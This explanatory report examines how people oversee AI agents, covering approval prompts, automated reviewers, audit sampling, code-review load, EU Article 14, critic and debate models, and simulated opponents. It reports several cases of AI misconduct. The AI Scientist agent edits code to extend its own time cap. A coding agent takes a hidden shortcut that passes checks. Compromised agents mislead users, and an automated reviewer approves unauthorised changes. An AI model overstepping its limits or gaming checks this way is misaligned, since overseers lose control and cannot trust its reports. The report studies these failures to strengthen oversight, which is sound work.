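
*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes when automated checks don't flag them. Thirty-six people completed Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes wrote code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes introduced a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the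 defect but misread it. Participants were active throughout, so a log of their clicks and messages would have made their oversight look better than it was.

Deliberate deception is even harder to spot. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026, *Are You Sure?*) found in an experiment with 303 people that only 8.6% noticed when an attacker was using their compromised agent to mislead them.

The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Pausing helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't prevent confident mistakes. Only 11% of the pauses were requests for approval or confirmation.

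Anthropic argues from these data that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the experiments on approval largely support it. There is much less evidence for its alternative, that people should be in a position to monitor and intervene. In the closest test, Li and colleagues planted attacks in agents while people worked with them, and the result gives little reason to expect that people will notice when they need to step in.

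### Letting another model review the actions

In automated review, a second model takes over most approvals. Anthropic's version lets low-risk actions such as reading files through without a check. For the rest, it reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanation, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about whether the user authorised it. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative, and after repeated blocks the user is consulted again. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions now start in this mode on every plan. The reviewer can still fail badly when a request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version let through most of the changes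 the user hadn't authorised in a stress test of deliberately ambiguous requests. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users may also struggle to tell what an automated reviewer will allow, and therefore which actions still need their own attention. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

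Testers approved many dangerous commands even early in a session, so Anthropic's advice about high-stakes changes seems sound only if the review is very different from an ordinary approval prompt. Before letting an agent alter a customer database, for example, a developer could take ten minutes to read a plain description of the changes and confirm that a backup exists. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed go further and carry out deletions or system changes themselves. Cyprus Mail reports that, for staff who check an agent's payments and invoices, the market research firm IDC recommends showing the agent's output beside the original documents and saving prominent warnings for real exceptions. These are sensible ways to make checking easier, but none of the experiments above measured how many errors people catch with them, so an employer would still need later audits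 to find out.

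## What can people set beforehand and check afterwards?

A person has a few seconds to answer each approval prompt. They have more time before an agent starts and after it finishes, and much of the real oversight seems to happen then. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers did little monitoring in real time. Their oversight started before they wrote a prompt, with settings and plans, and its most visible part was reviewing the finished work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

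### Limits that work when nobody is watching

In the suspicious website example, a security team could settle five things before the model sees its first alert.

| What the team sets | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Contain infected computers without interrupting customer payments | The model interprets "interrupting" more narrowly than the team meant |
| Access | The model can read logs but can't reach the payment servers | The model misuses access that it needs for the job |
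| Spending | At most 20 quarantines an hour and $50 of computing a day | Twenty wrong quarantines fit within the limit |
| Reversibility | An analyst can lift any quarantine, and the model can't wipe a disk | Staff lose an hour's work before anyone lifts it |
| Escalation | Alerts about the finance director's computer go to an analyst | A serious case doesn't match the rule |

A limit is much stronger if software outside the agent enforces it. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, an agent for automating research, whose users could cap how long an experiment ran. When experiments went over the cap, the agent tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, uses the case as an example of an agent bypassing its user's constraint. The agent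 could apparently access the code that set the cap, so the cap worked only if the agent left it alone. A cap applied by the operating system would have ended the run whatever code the agent wrote.

Some limits are too vague for a model or an auditor to apply consistently, because people can't agree on what breaks them. Google's g-AMIE interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses to a physician. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) barred it from giving patients individual medical advice. A second model checked every reply and could revise it up to three times. Raters judged that g-AMIE followed the rule in 90% of consultations, compared with 72% for early-career physicians under the same rule. But when three raters labelled earlier conversations for medical advice, they agreed only 80% of the time.

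Reversible actions give people time to find mistakes. An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. The holding period has to be longer than the gap between audits, because a weekly audit is no help if the folder empties every night. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a customer list outside the company.

Escalation rules decide which cases go to a person. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter to Singapore's Business Times from a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, suggests four criteria for banks: the effect on the customer, the money at risk, whether the action is reversible, and how uncertain the case is. Uncertainty is the least dependable of these if the agent has to report it, because agents don't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. Ordinary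 software can check the others more easily. For example, a bank could send staff every payment that is above $5,000 or goes to a new recipient, however confident the agent is.

Health services already use different triggers for involving a person. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. It passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. Mo, a telehealth chatbot, doesn't handle high-risk conversations, and a general practitioner has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. Rating every reply takes a lot of a doctor's time. The letter in The Business Times cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

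An employer should work out the staffing before choosing a rule for when an agent escalates cases. If the agent handles 1,000 cases a day and escalates 5% of them, and each escalated case takes six minutes, one person spends five hours a day on them. At 15%, they take 15 hours, more than one person can do in a shift.

### From the goal to what the agent does

Limits can rule out some actions, but they can't ensure that the agent does the permitted work properly. An agent turns the user's goal into a plan and then carries it out, often changing the plan as it works. Passi and Singh use the term *goal-plan-execution gap* for the resulting difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did.

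A team at a computational biology laboratory tested coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies near a small light to compare how fast they moved with the light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates averages for each fly and then averages those across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and would have passed, but a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps.

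A second task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher could check the labels quickly by plotting the two front legs and seeing whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. The plot can expose a serious mistake early, but it can miss a small one. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

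*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a similar problem in genetics. An agent sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, which produced groups that made no biological sense. Separate audit agents helped to expose this after the run, so a human auditor doesn't have to search alone. The scientist still had to look beyond the reported statistical significance to judge whether the analysis had any value.

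Passi and Singh argue that people can step in usefully only if they know the agent's weaknesses, can see what it is doing and have enough control to change it. Steering, their word for configuring and guiding an agent before it runs, requires people to predict its mistakes. The laboratory team debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run. The team also worried that a detailed prompt would give away the solution and spoil the test. For an ordinary user, writing out the whole method may take as long as doing the task. It may be enough to state the few steps where a shortcut would ruin the result, such as "average each fly separately first",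 but the user has to know which steps those are.

Monitoring requires people to make sense of the work while it is still changing. Auditing removes the time pressure but leaves a lot to read. In one example, five agents worked together to find which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading, before answering. Looking up the birthplaces would be an easier way to check the answer than reading the log. A similar shortcut wouldn't work for the fruit fly analysis, because its value depends on how the agent reached the answer.

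This fieldwork covers one laboratory, so it can't show how common such errors are. If anything, the team was better placed than most to find them, because its job was to test the agents. Tools may make such errors easier to find. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that look for important choices an agent never showed the user, along with the evidence for them.

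### How many actions does an auditor need to check?

Few organisations can afford to read every log, so an auditor usually checks a sample. Suppose a share *f* of the agent's actions are faulty, the auditor recognises a share *d* of the faults in front of them, and they check *n* actions at random. Then:

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

If 1% of actions are faulty, the results are:

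| Actions checked | Auditor recognises every fault | Auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95% |

An auditor who recognises half the faults has to check twice as many actions to be equally sure of finding one. Finding none is also weaker evidence that faults are rare. If a perfect auditor finds no faults in 300 actions, the true fault rate is probably below 1%, but if the auditor recognises only half the faults, it could be as high as 2%.

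A team can estimate *d* by secretly adding known faults to the sample. If auditors catch 20 of 40 planted faults, *d* is about one half, though it will vary with the kind of fault. With the fruit fly shortcut, *d* was zero for anyone checking only final answers, so no sample would have been large enough to reveal it.

Auditing a random sample of an agent's actions can estimate how often it makes faults, but will miss most of them unless the sample is large. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% are faulty, an auditor who recognizes every fault they see and checks 300 actions at random will find about three faults and miss 97. The auditor can catch more by concentrating on risky actions. If the 500 riskiest actions contain 60 of the 100 faults, checking 300 of those at random would find about 36. The auditor still needs to check a small random sample of the rest, in case the team is wrong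 about which actions are risky.

The formula assumes that the auditor picks individual actions from the whole log. Six complete sessions of 50 actions each also contain 300 actions, but if all the faults are in 1% of the sessions, the auditor has only about a 6% chance of opening a faulty one. However, an auditor who looks at isolated actions might never notice that an agent had used one fly to represent the group. Checking many scattered actions and a few complete sessions would address both problems.

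### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Developers have long submitted code changes as *pull requests*, which a colleague usually reviews before they join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a software company with 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached the goal, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

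There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more, although these percentages suggest they reviewed less. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. An approval without a comment can follow a careful reading, but reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention, and most of the extra code didn't get it.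 The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The company's basic measures of quality didn't get worse. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they weren't more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage, because these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain. Counting reversals is also less reliable when fewer people read the code, because fewer people can notice what needs reversing. Alternatively, the automated reviewers may have caught most of what people would have caught. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

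Other projects have seen a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

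### Checking the work before it has consequences

Code review happens after a change is written but before it takes effect. Google tested a similar arrangement in medicine with g-AMIE, an AI system that interviewed a patient, then wrote a case summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later read and edited these, then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The patient received no diagnosis until the physician had signed off, so the review could happen later without exposing the patient to unreviewed errors.

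Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews and paperwork under the same rules. The overseeing physicians didn't know who had prepared each case. After their edits, the top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other group. Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than full consultations by text had taken in an earlier study.

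The physicians' edits to g-AMIE's notes rarely improved the diagnosis. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved it in about four of the 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and made no difference in the rest. Editing helped more often when people had prepared the case, improving the diagnosis in 20% of the scenarios prepared by early-career physicians. This fits the earlier accuracy formulas, in which a weaker judge finds it hard to improve on a stronger one.

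That may be too harsh on the overseers. They consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and many of their edits only shortened its long notes. They may also have disagreed with the independent physicians about what a good note contains. Google planted no errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often the overseers would have caught a dangerous one. It also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, in simulated consultations, and the clinicians had no specific training in this way of working. Still, the overseers found the reviewing demanding, and they saved time because they no longer had to conduct the interview.

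### Who answers for a mistake?

The overseeing physician is responsible for the diagnosis, even though their edits seldom improved it. Laws on human oversight often create the same situation. The best-known is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

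Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggested that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because a government can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. The research predates today's language models,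 but the newer experiments on advice and approvals mostly support it. The requirement to be aware of automation bias looks especially weak, because physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when some of the advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law's focus on providers doesn't properly address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a provider can't control how many cases an employer gives each reviewer.

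When oversight fails, the overseer may take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing its cooling water. The control room did not directly display a crucial water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters, but early headlines blamed human error. A developer who approves a faulty AI-written change after their reviewing load has doubled could easily end up in the same position.

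Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that organisations use oversight requirements partly to manage who is liable. That is a reason to be suspicious of the requirements, but it doesn't show that the human overseer should be removed. Even Green rejects simply leaving governments to rely on automated judgments, and notes the argument that justice for individuals requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics or context. Someone refused a benefit may have a good case for receiving it that isn't in the data, and needs a person with the power to listen and reverse the decision. A person can also stop a system that is obviously failing, such as one that rejects every applicant from the same town. Most of the experiments with discouraging results tested whether people notice subtle errors, and in one of them programmers readily spotted the visible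 failures.

The strongest reasons for keeping the duty are therefore appeal, accountability and the power to stop a system, much more than catching routine errors. Even then, the overseer needs real authority. Passi and Singh recommend that employers specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo its work, and give those people the time and training to do so. Green would go further and require agencies to publish evidence that their oversight works, and to win public approval before they use an algorithm at all. Article 14 doesn't go that far, but it does require oversight to be effective. Regulators could interpret that as requiring companies to measure what share of faults their reviewers catch, which companies could do by planting known faults in the work they review. A company whose reviewers missed most of the planted faults would then have to change the system or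 the workload, rather than simply blame the reviewers.

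## Does a model that argues the other side improve decisions?

A reviewer who misses faults in a model's work could ask a second model to act as an adversarial simulator, in this case a critic that argues against the work. In experiments, people judge better when they hear two models argue opposite sides or when a critic points to a specific flaw they can check. There is less evidence that a model helps by objecting to whatever a group thinks.

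### Appointed and genuine dissenters

A *devil's advocate* is assigned to argue against the favoured option, whatever they believe. Researchers have generally found that using one helps. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a summary of the research in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report a similar advantage over groups that rely on experts without arguing.

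Real disagreement seems to work better still. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants sat at computers and discussed compensation for an injury with three other people, whose messages were scripted. In some groups, one of the three argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed this person meant it, and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Afterwards, participants who believed the dissent was genuine listed thoughts on both sides, while those who believed they had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their original view.

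In the second experiment, groups were asked to solve a management problem. People proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they thought the dissent was genuine. There was no such benefit when the experimenter had assigned the role of devil's advocate, even if everyone knew that the person playing it believed the arguments. One of Nemeth's explanations is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

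Nemeth measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone made the right decision. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, came closer to a workplace decision by testing 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to stop members looking only for information that supported the option they favoured. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing option when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. An appointed advocate may therefore be most useful for bringing out disagreement that already exists.

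A model instructed to object resembles the appointed advocate. People know why it is objecting, and it keeps objecting even if they win the argument. Its main advantage is that no colleague has to risk their standing by taking the role. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) also cites research in which people given the role struggled to argue for points they didn't believe.

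Models may have a similar weakness. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral and opinion questions with another model as judge. They were more persuasive when defending the answer they had consistently given beforehand. So a team could ask a model for its answer before showing it the group's, and have it argue only if the two differ. That would be closer to genuine dissent. But Nemeth's dissenters all used the same script, so the benefit she found came from what listeners believed about the dissenter. The team would therefore have to know that the model had reached its answer independently.

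### Groups with a model as devil's advocate

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 groups of two or three people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person read a short profile and made a prediction, then saw an AI system's prediction, discussed the case with the group and voted. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the system's training data. On the cases in the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

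Some groups had no devil's advocate, while the others had one of four versions built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Each version objected to either the AI system's prediction or the group's initial majority view, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or kept replying to people who defended the view it was attacking.

Of the four versions of a devil's advocate that the researchers tested, only the one that kept arguing against the AI system made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, probably about seven percentage points at most. Chance could easily explain it (p = 0.047), because the researchers tested the four versions on several measures. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI system when it was wrong, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a devil's advocate reduces overreliance.

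This is less surprising given that the advocate objected to every prediction, right or wrong, so an objection alone was not a sign of an error. The researchers also hadn't told it what was missing from the training data. In one group it generated a good question, whether the system was biased against Black defendants, but it had no evidence to offer.

The arguing also had social drawbacks. Participants in the most accurate condition gave their own performance the lowest ratings, and they valued their teammates' information less than people without a devil's advocate did. Some people, including one who wrote "Let the devil dance by its own," stopped listening when the model repeated itself.

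*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) also found that people ignored the model. Each of the 24 groups had three "senior" members who favoured one option and a "junior" who favoured another. When a model posted its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied with the discussion, but the final decisions barely changed. In another version, juniors could privately send their objections to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then felt less safe and less satisfied than with no model. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The seniors couldn't tell that the objection was genuine, so it lost the advantage that Nemeth found in sincere dissent.

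A more recent experiment had a much better result, although it tested more than a devil's advocate. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. After each message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It stepped in only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. GPT-5 could learn the candidates' ratings only from the conversation.

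All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the model and 32.6% of groups without it. Most participants received both summaries and counterarguments, so the experiment can't show how much the counterarguments contributed. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and only unanimous groups could count as correct, so some of the improvement may come from the model helping people agree. But when the model addressed the whole group, members revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7), so they probably had better information too.

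### Critics that look for flaws

A critic can also comment on a particular piece of work, which gives people a claim to check. OpenAI's CriticGPT, built on GPT-4, is an early example that still illustrates the main trade-off. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. Contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write the kind they preferred.

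CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. OpenAI could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and changing how much credit each additional comment received when choosing between them.

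Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments instead of a blank page often deleted comments but less often added any, so they removed some false claims without finding many more bugs. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs, and much more thorough than those of people working alone. This division of work makes sense because a person can check a claim about a particular line of code more easily than search the whole program.

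A hypothetical example shows why the number of false alarms matters. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts contain a serious error. One critic model makes 12 comments, six of which identify real errors, and another makes 60 comments, nine of which do. If each comment takes ten minutes to check, the reviewer needs eight more hours to find three more errors with the second critic. If the reviewer gets tired and reads only half of the second critic's comments, they would probably find four or five errors, fewer than with the first critic.

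OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. The other 76% of its reports took up a contractor's time without revealing anything that serious.

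These tests used short pieces of code, but current agents change many files at once, so a reviewer can't always check a complaint by looking at one line.

### Two models arguing before a human judge

Some false objections sound convincing. In 2018, AI safety researchers proposed *debate* as a method for supervising systems more capable than people. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

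Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both on claims about COVID-19. Their 68 judges, who held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease, could question the models. These were versions of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known developments in science and technology.

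| Topic | Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One model | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | One model | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise from 41.3% probably overstates the real improvement. Random guessing would give 50%, so some people may have been unlucky with a first guess and then guessed again. But in another part of the experiment, scores rose from 52% to 63% after people read a debate. That increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it was in the same direction.

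Rahman and colleagues also measured how judges responded when a single model opposed their first answer. Judges who were wrong switched to the right answer 74.7% of the time, but those who were right gave up their answer 50.7% of the time, so people could only partly tell good objections from bad ones.

These figures suggest that constant opposition does more harm than good when more than about 60% of people's first answers are right. If a share *a* of first answers are right, a model that always opposes them corrects 0.747(1 − *a*) of all answers and spoils 0.507*a*, and the two are equal when *a* is about 60%. The judges whom the model opposed were right 62.8% of the time at first and 58.7% afterwards. The threshold will differ with other people, topics and models, and an openly appointed devil's advocate might change fewer answers, whether right or wrong. Still, the result is a reason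 not to have a model attack every decision of a team that is usually right.

In a debate, the other side can reply to a false objection. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one model. Judges with sceptical views showed no clear difference between the two formats.

Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

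### A critic with the same blind spots

A critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the adviser. In the alert example, a copy of the model that reads the same logs would probably also miss the second infected machine.

Carro and colleagues found signs of this when panels of seven models read a debate, judged it and then discussed their answers. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels that mixed models from three companies. On panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could be due to chance. Judges in the minority on the single-model panels were also more likely to abandon a right answer (16.5%) than to correct a wrong one (8.6%). On mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers also gave the judges on the mixed panels different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

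It therefore makes sense to use a critic model from another company, but even different models share many errors, so giving the critic different evidence may help more. For example, the model that argued about reoffending could have made a stronger case if the researchers had given it a description of the training data.

### When should the critic speak?

None of these experiments varied only the timing of the objection, so the best time to raise it is partly inferred. People may anchor on an objection raised before anyone has formed a view, as they do on other advice. If it comes after the group has publicly agreed, members may defend the decision they have just made.

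The best time for the model to object is probably after each person has privately recorded an answer but before the group commits. If those answers show real disagreement, the group may only need to discuss it. If everyone agrees quickly and nobody has considered an alternative, the model should object, which is roughly the rule that Córdova and colleagues gave GPT-5. Lee and colleagues instead had their model speak every eight messages, and one junior participant complained that the wait made it hard to raise a point at the right time.

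The critic shouldn't argue last. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judge favoured whichever debater spoke second and could answer the other's latest argument. The judge was a model, and people may not share this bias, but a team can easily avoid the problem by having the adviser and the critic submit their arguments at the same time.

After hearing both sides, people may decide more accurately by voting separately than by talking until they agree. In the 2026 debate experiment, weighting each person's vote by their confidence gave the right answer 65.3% of the time, the highest score of any arrangement with human judges. Further discussion barely changed individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

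## Can a model stand in for a real adversary?

A model can act as a critic, attacking an argument or a piece of work, or it can play an opponent with its own aims, such as a hacker, an angry customer or an enemy president. It can be a useful stand-in for a real opponent when people can check what they learn against something real, but it is poor at predicting what a particular enemy would do. How closely it has to resemble the real opponent depends on the purpose of the exercise.

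| Use | Example | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a system's defences | The model tries to break into a copy of a company's network | It finds weaknesses that a real attacker could use |
| Rehearsing a hard encounter | An employee practises with a simulated angry customer | It reacts to good and bad moves roughly as a person would |
| Exploring strategy in a wargame | Models lead two governments in a crisis | It makes the choices a real government would make, about as often |

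Resemblance to a real adversary matters least when a model is used to test defences. If the model breaks into a copy of the network, the weakness exists, even if the model behaved very little like a human hacker. Resemblance matters most in a wargame, because the only result is what the players chose.

### The parts of a simulated opponent

A simulated opponent needs a role, a goal, private information, rules and a referee. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a nuclear crisis game with all five, in which language models lead two fictional countries.

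- *Role*: a written profile describes each leader. President Alpha is cautious and worried about looking weak, while Premier Beta is unpredictable and willing to take large risks.
- *Goal*: one side presses for advantage and the other defends, in a scenario such as a dispute over an alliance or a threat to a regime's survival.
- *Private information*: each side gets its own intelligence report on the other. If a nuclear move goes further than a leader intended, only that leader learns it was an accident.
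- *Rules*: in each turn, both leaders choose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announce what they intend to do, and can bluff.
- *Referee*: the game's software reveals both choices, works out losses and changes in territory, occasionally triggers an accident, and declares a winner.

A game's scoring rules can shape a model's behaviour as much as its assigned role does. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more extreme action generally gains territory in proportion to how much further it went than the other side, and a large enough lead in territory wins. A model that escalates may just be playing well under those rules, so readers need to know how the game is scored to interpret the results.

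### How a model opponent can get stuck

Zhu uses rock-paper-scissors to argue that model opponents can settle on play that differs from the game-theoretic optimum. When a win earns one point and a loss subtracts one, the optimum is to choose each move at random with equal probability, because an opponent can exploit any other pattern. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*.

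In Zhu's version, an attacker and a defender each choose one of five instructions for a language model, such as to copy the opponent's past behaviour. The model turns the instruction into probabilities of playing rock, paper or scissors. A pair of instructions is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by switching to another instruction on its own list.

The chapter's own numbers show that a pair of strategies Zhu treats as stable is unstable. The attacker copies the opponent and plays rock, paper and scissors 30%, 40% and 30% of the time. The defender responds to the attacker's past moves and plays rock, paper and scissors 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The defender could gain 0.02 points a round if it were instead told to anticipate bait and counter it. Zhu also gives the attacker's average gain as 0.02 points a round, when these frequencies make it zero.

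The argument still works with another pair from the same lists. Suppose the defender keeps playing paper 60% of the time, and the attacker's instruction is to assume random play, which makes its model choose each move equally often. Against this defender:

attacker's average gain = 0.4 × (share of scissors − share of rock)

A person who noticed that the defender plays paper far too often would always play scissors and gain 0.4 points a round. But none of the attacker's five instructions makes its model play scissors more often than rock, so the attacker can't do better than zero. Every strategy does equally well against random play, so the defender has no reason to change either, and the pair is stable.

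The example shows why a bad habit could survive any number of games between two models if the opposing model can't exploit it. A person who trained against this defender would learn to play scissors every time, and would then lose to a real opponent who noticed and played rock. The odds seem to be invented for illustration, so the example doesn't show how often real models get stuck in such habits.

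### Rehearsing an argument

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, now an old model, to build a practice partner for conflicts at work and at home. When simply told to act out a conflict, the model became agreeable too quickly, even if the user had done nothing to resolve the dispute. An employee practicing with a simulated customer, for example, could have succeeded with almost any approach.

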